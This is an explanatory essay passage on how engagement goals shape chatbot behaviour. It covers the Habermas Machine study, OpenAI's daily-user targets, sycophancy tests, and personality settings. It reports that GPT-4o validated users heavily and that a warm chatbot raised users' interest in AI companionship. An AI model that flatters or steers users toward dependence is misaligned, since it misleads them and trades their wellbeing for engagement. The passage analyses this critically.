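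Across experiments with 5,734 participants, people preferred the Habermas Machine's statements to ones written by human mediators, and groups often moved closer to agreement. The method resembles the Diverse Approval ranking in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, which also relied on predicted approval. That ranking could only look for existing posts that both sides might value, while the Habermas Machine could write new statements. Its predictions were also checked by asking the participants themselves. Its voting rule counted individuals rather than opposing camps, so it did not require agreement across a divide as Community Notes does. The successful statements did, however, incorporate minority objections.

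This was a tool for groups with a shared question, not a way to train an assistant's everyday answers. X's AI note writers come closer to routine use, since their notes need approval from people with different viewpoints. In April 2025, OpenAI said it was exploring "broader, democratic feedback" so that ChatGPT's default behaviour would reflect different cultural values. It did not say whose approval would count or what would happen when groups disagreed.

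### What OpenAI says it is aiming for

OpenAI describes its aim as "healthy engagement". A spokeswoman, Hannah Wong, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries in 2025 that the company builds ChatGPT to help users reach their goals, and watches whether they return "because that shows ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to." Return visits are reasonable evidence of usefulness when someone uses ChatGPT to fix code, but weaker evidence when someone comes back for reassurance, and a count of daily users doesn't separate the two.

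In August of that year, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o as the default with GPT-5, which validated users less and, according to a comparison by Common Sense Media and Stanford psychiatrists, was better at detecting mental health problems. Some users found it cold and felt they had lost a friend. But in October, Turley told staff that the safer version was not connecting with users and that OpenAI faced its greatest competitive pressure yet. His message linked to a list of goals, including raising the number of daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

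Such a goal doesn't mean that OpenAI trained its models on return visits. As with feeds, a company's goal, launch tests and training signals can all differ. But the goal affects which updates managers want to release, and good return figures helped the April update pass its launch review. The new rule on blocking releases therefore matters most when a model does well on daily use but badly on the sycophancy tests.

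OpenAI also began letting customers choose ChatGPT's personality, with options such as "candid", "quirky" and "friendly", and announced that adults would be able to have erotic conversations. Like Bluesky's custom feeds, the personality settings give users some control. But a custom feed changes whose posts someone reads, while a friendlier assistant may change what the person wants from it. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, a month with a warm chatbot raised people's interest in AI companionship by about 6 points out of 100, so a user's later choice of a friendly setting may partly reflect the setting they started with.
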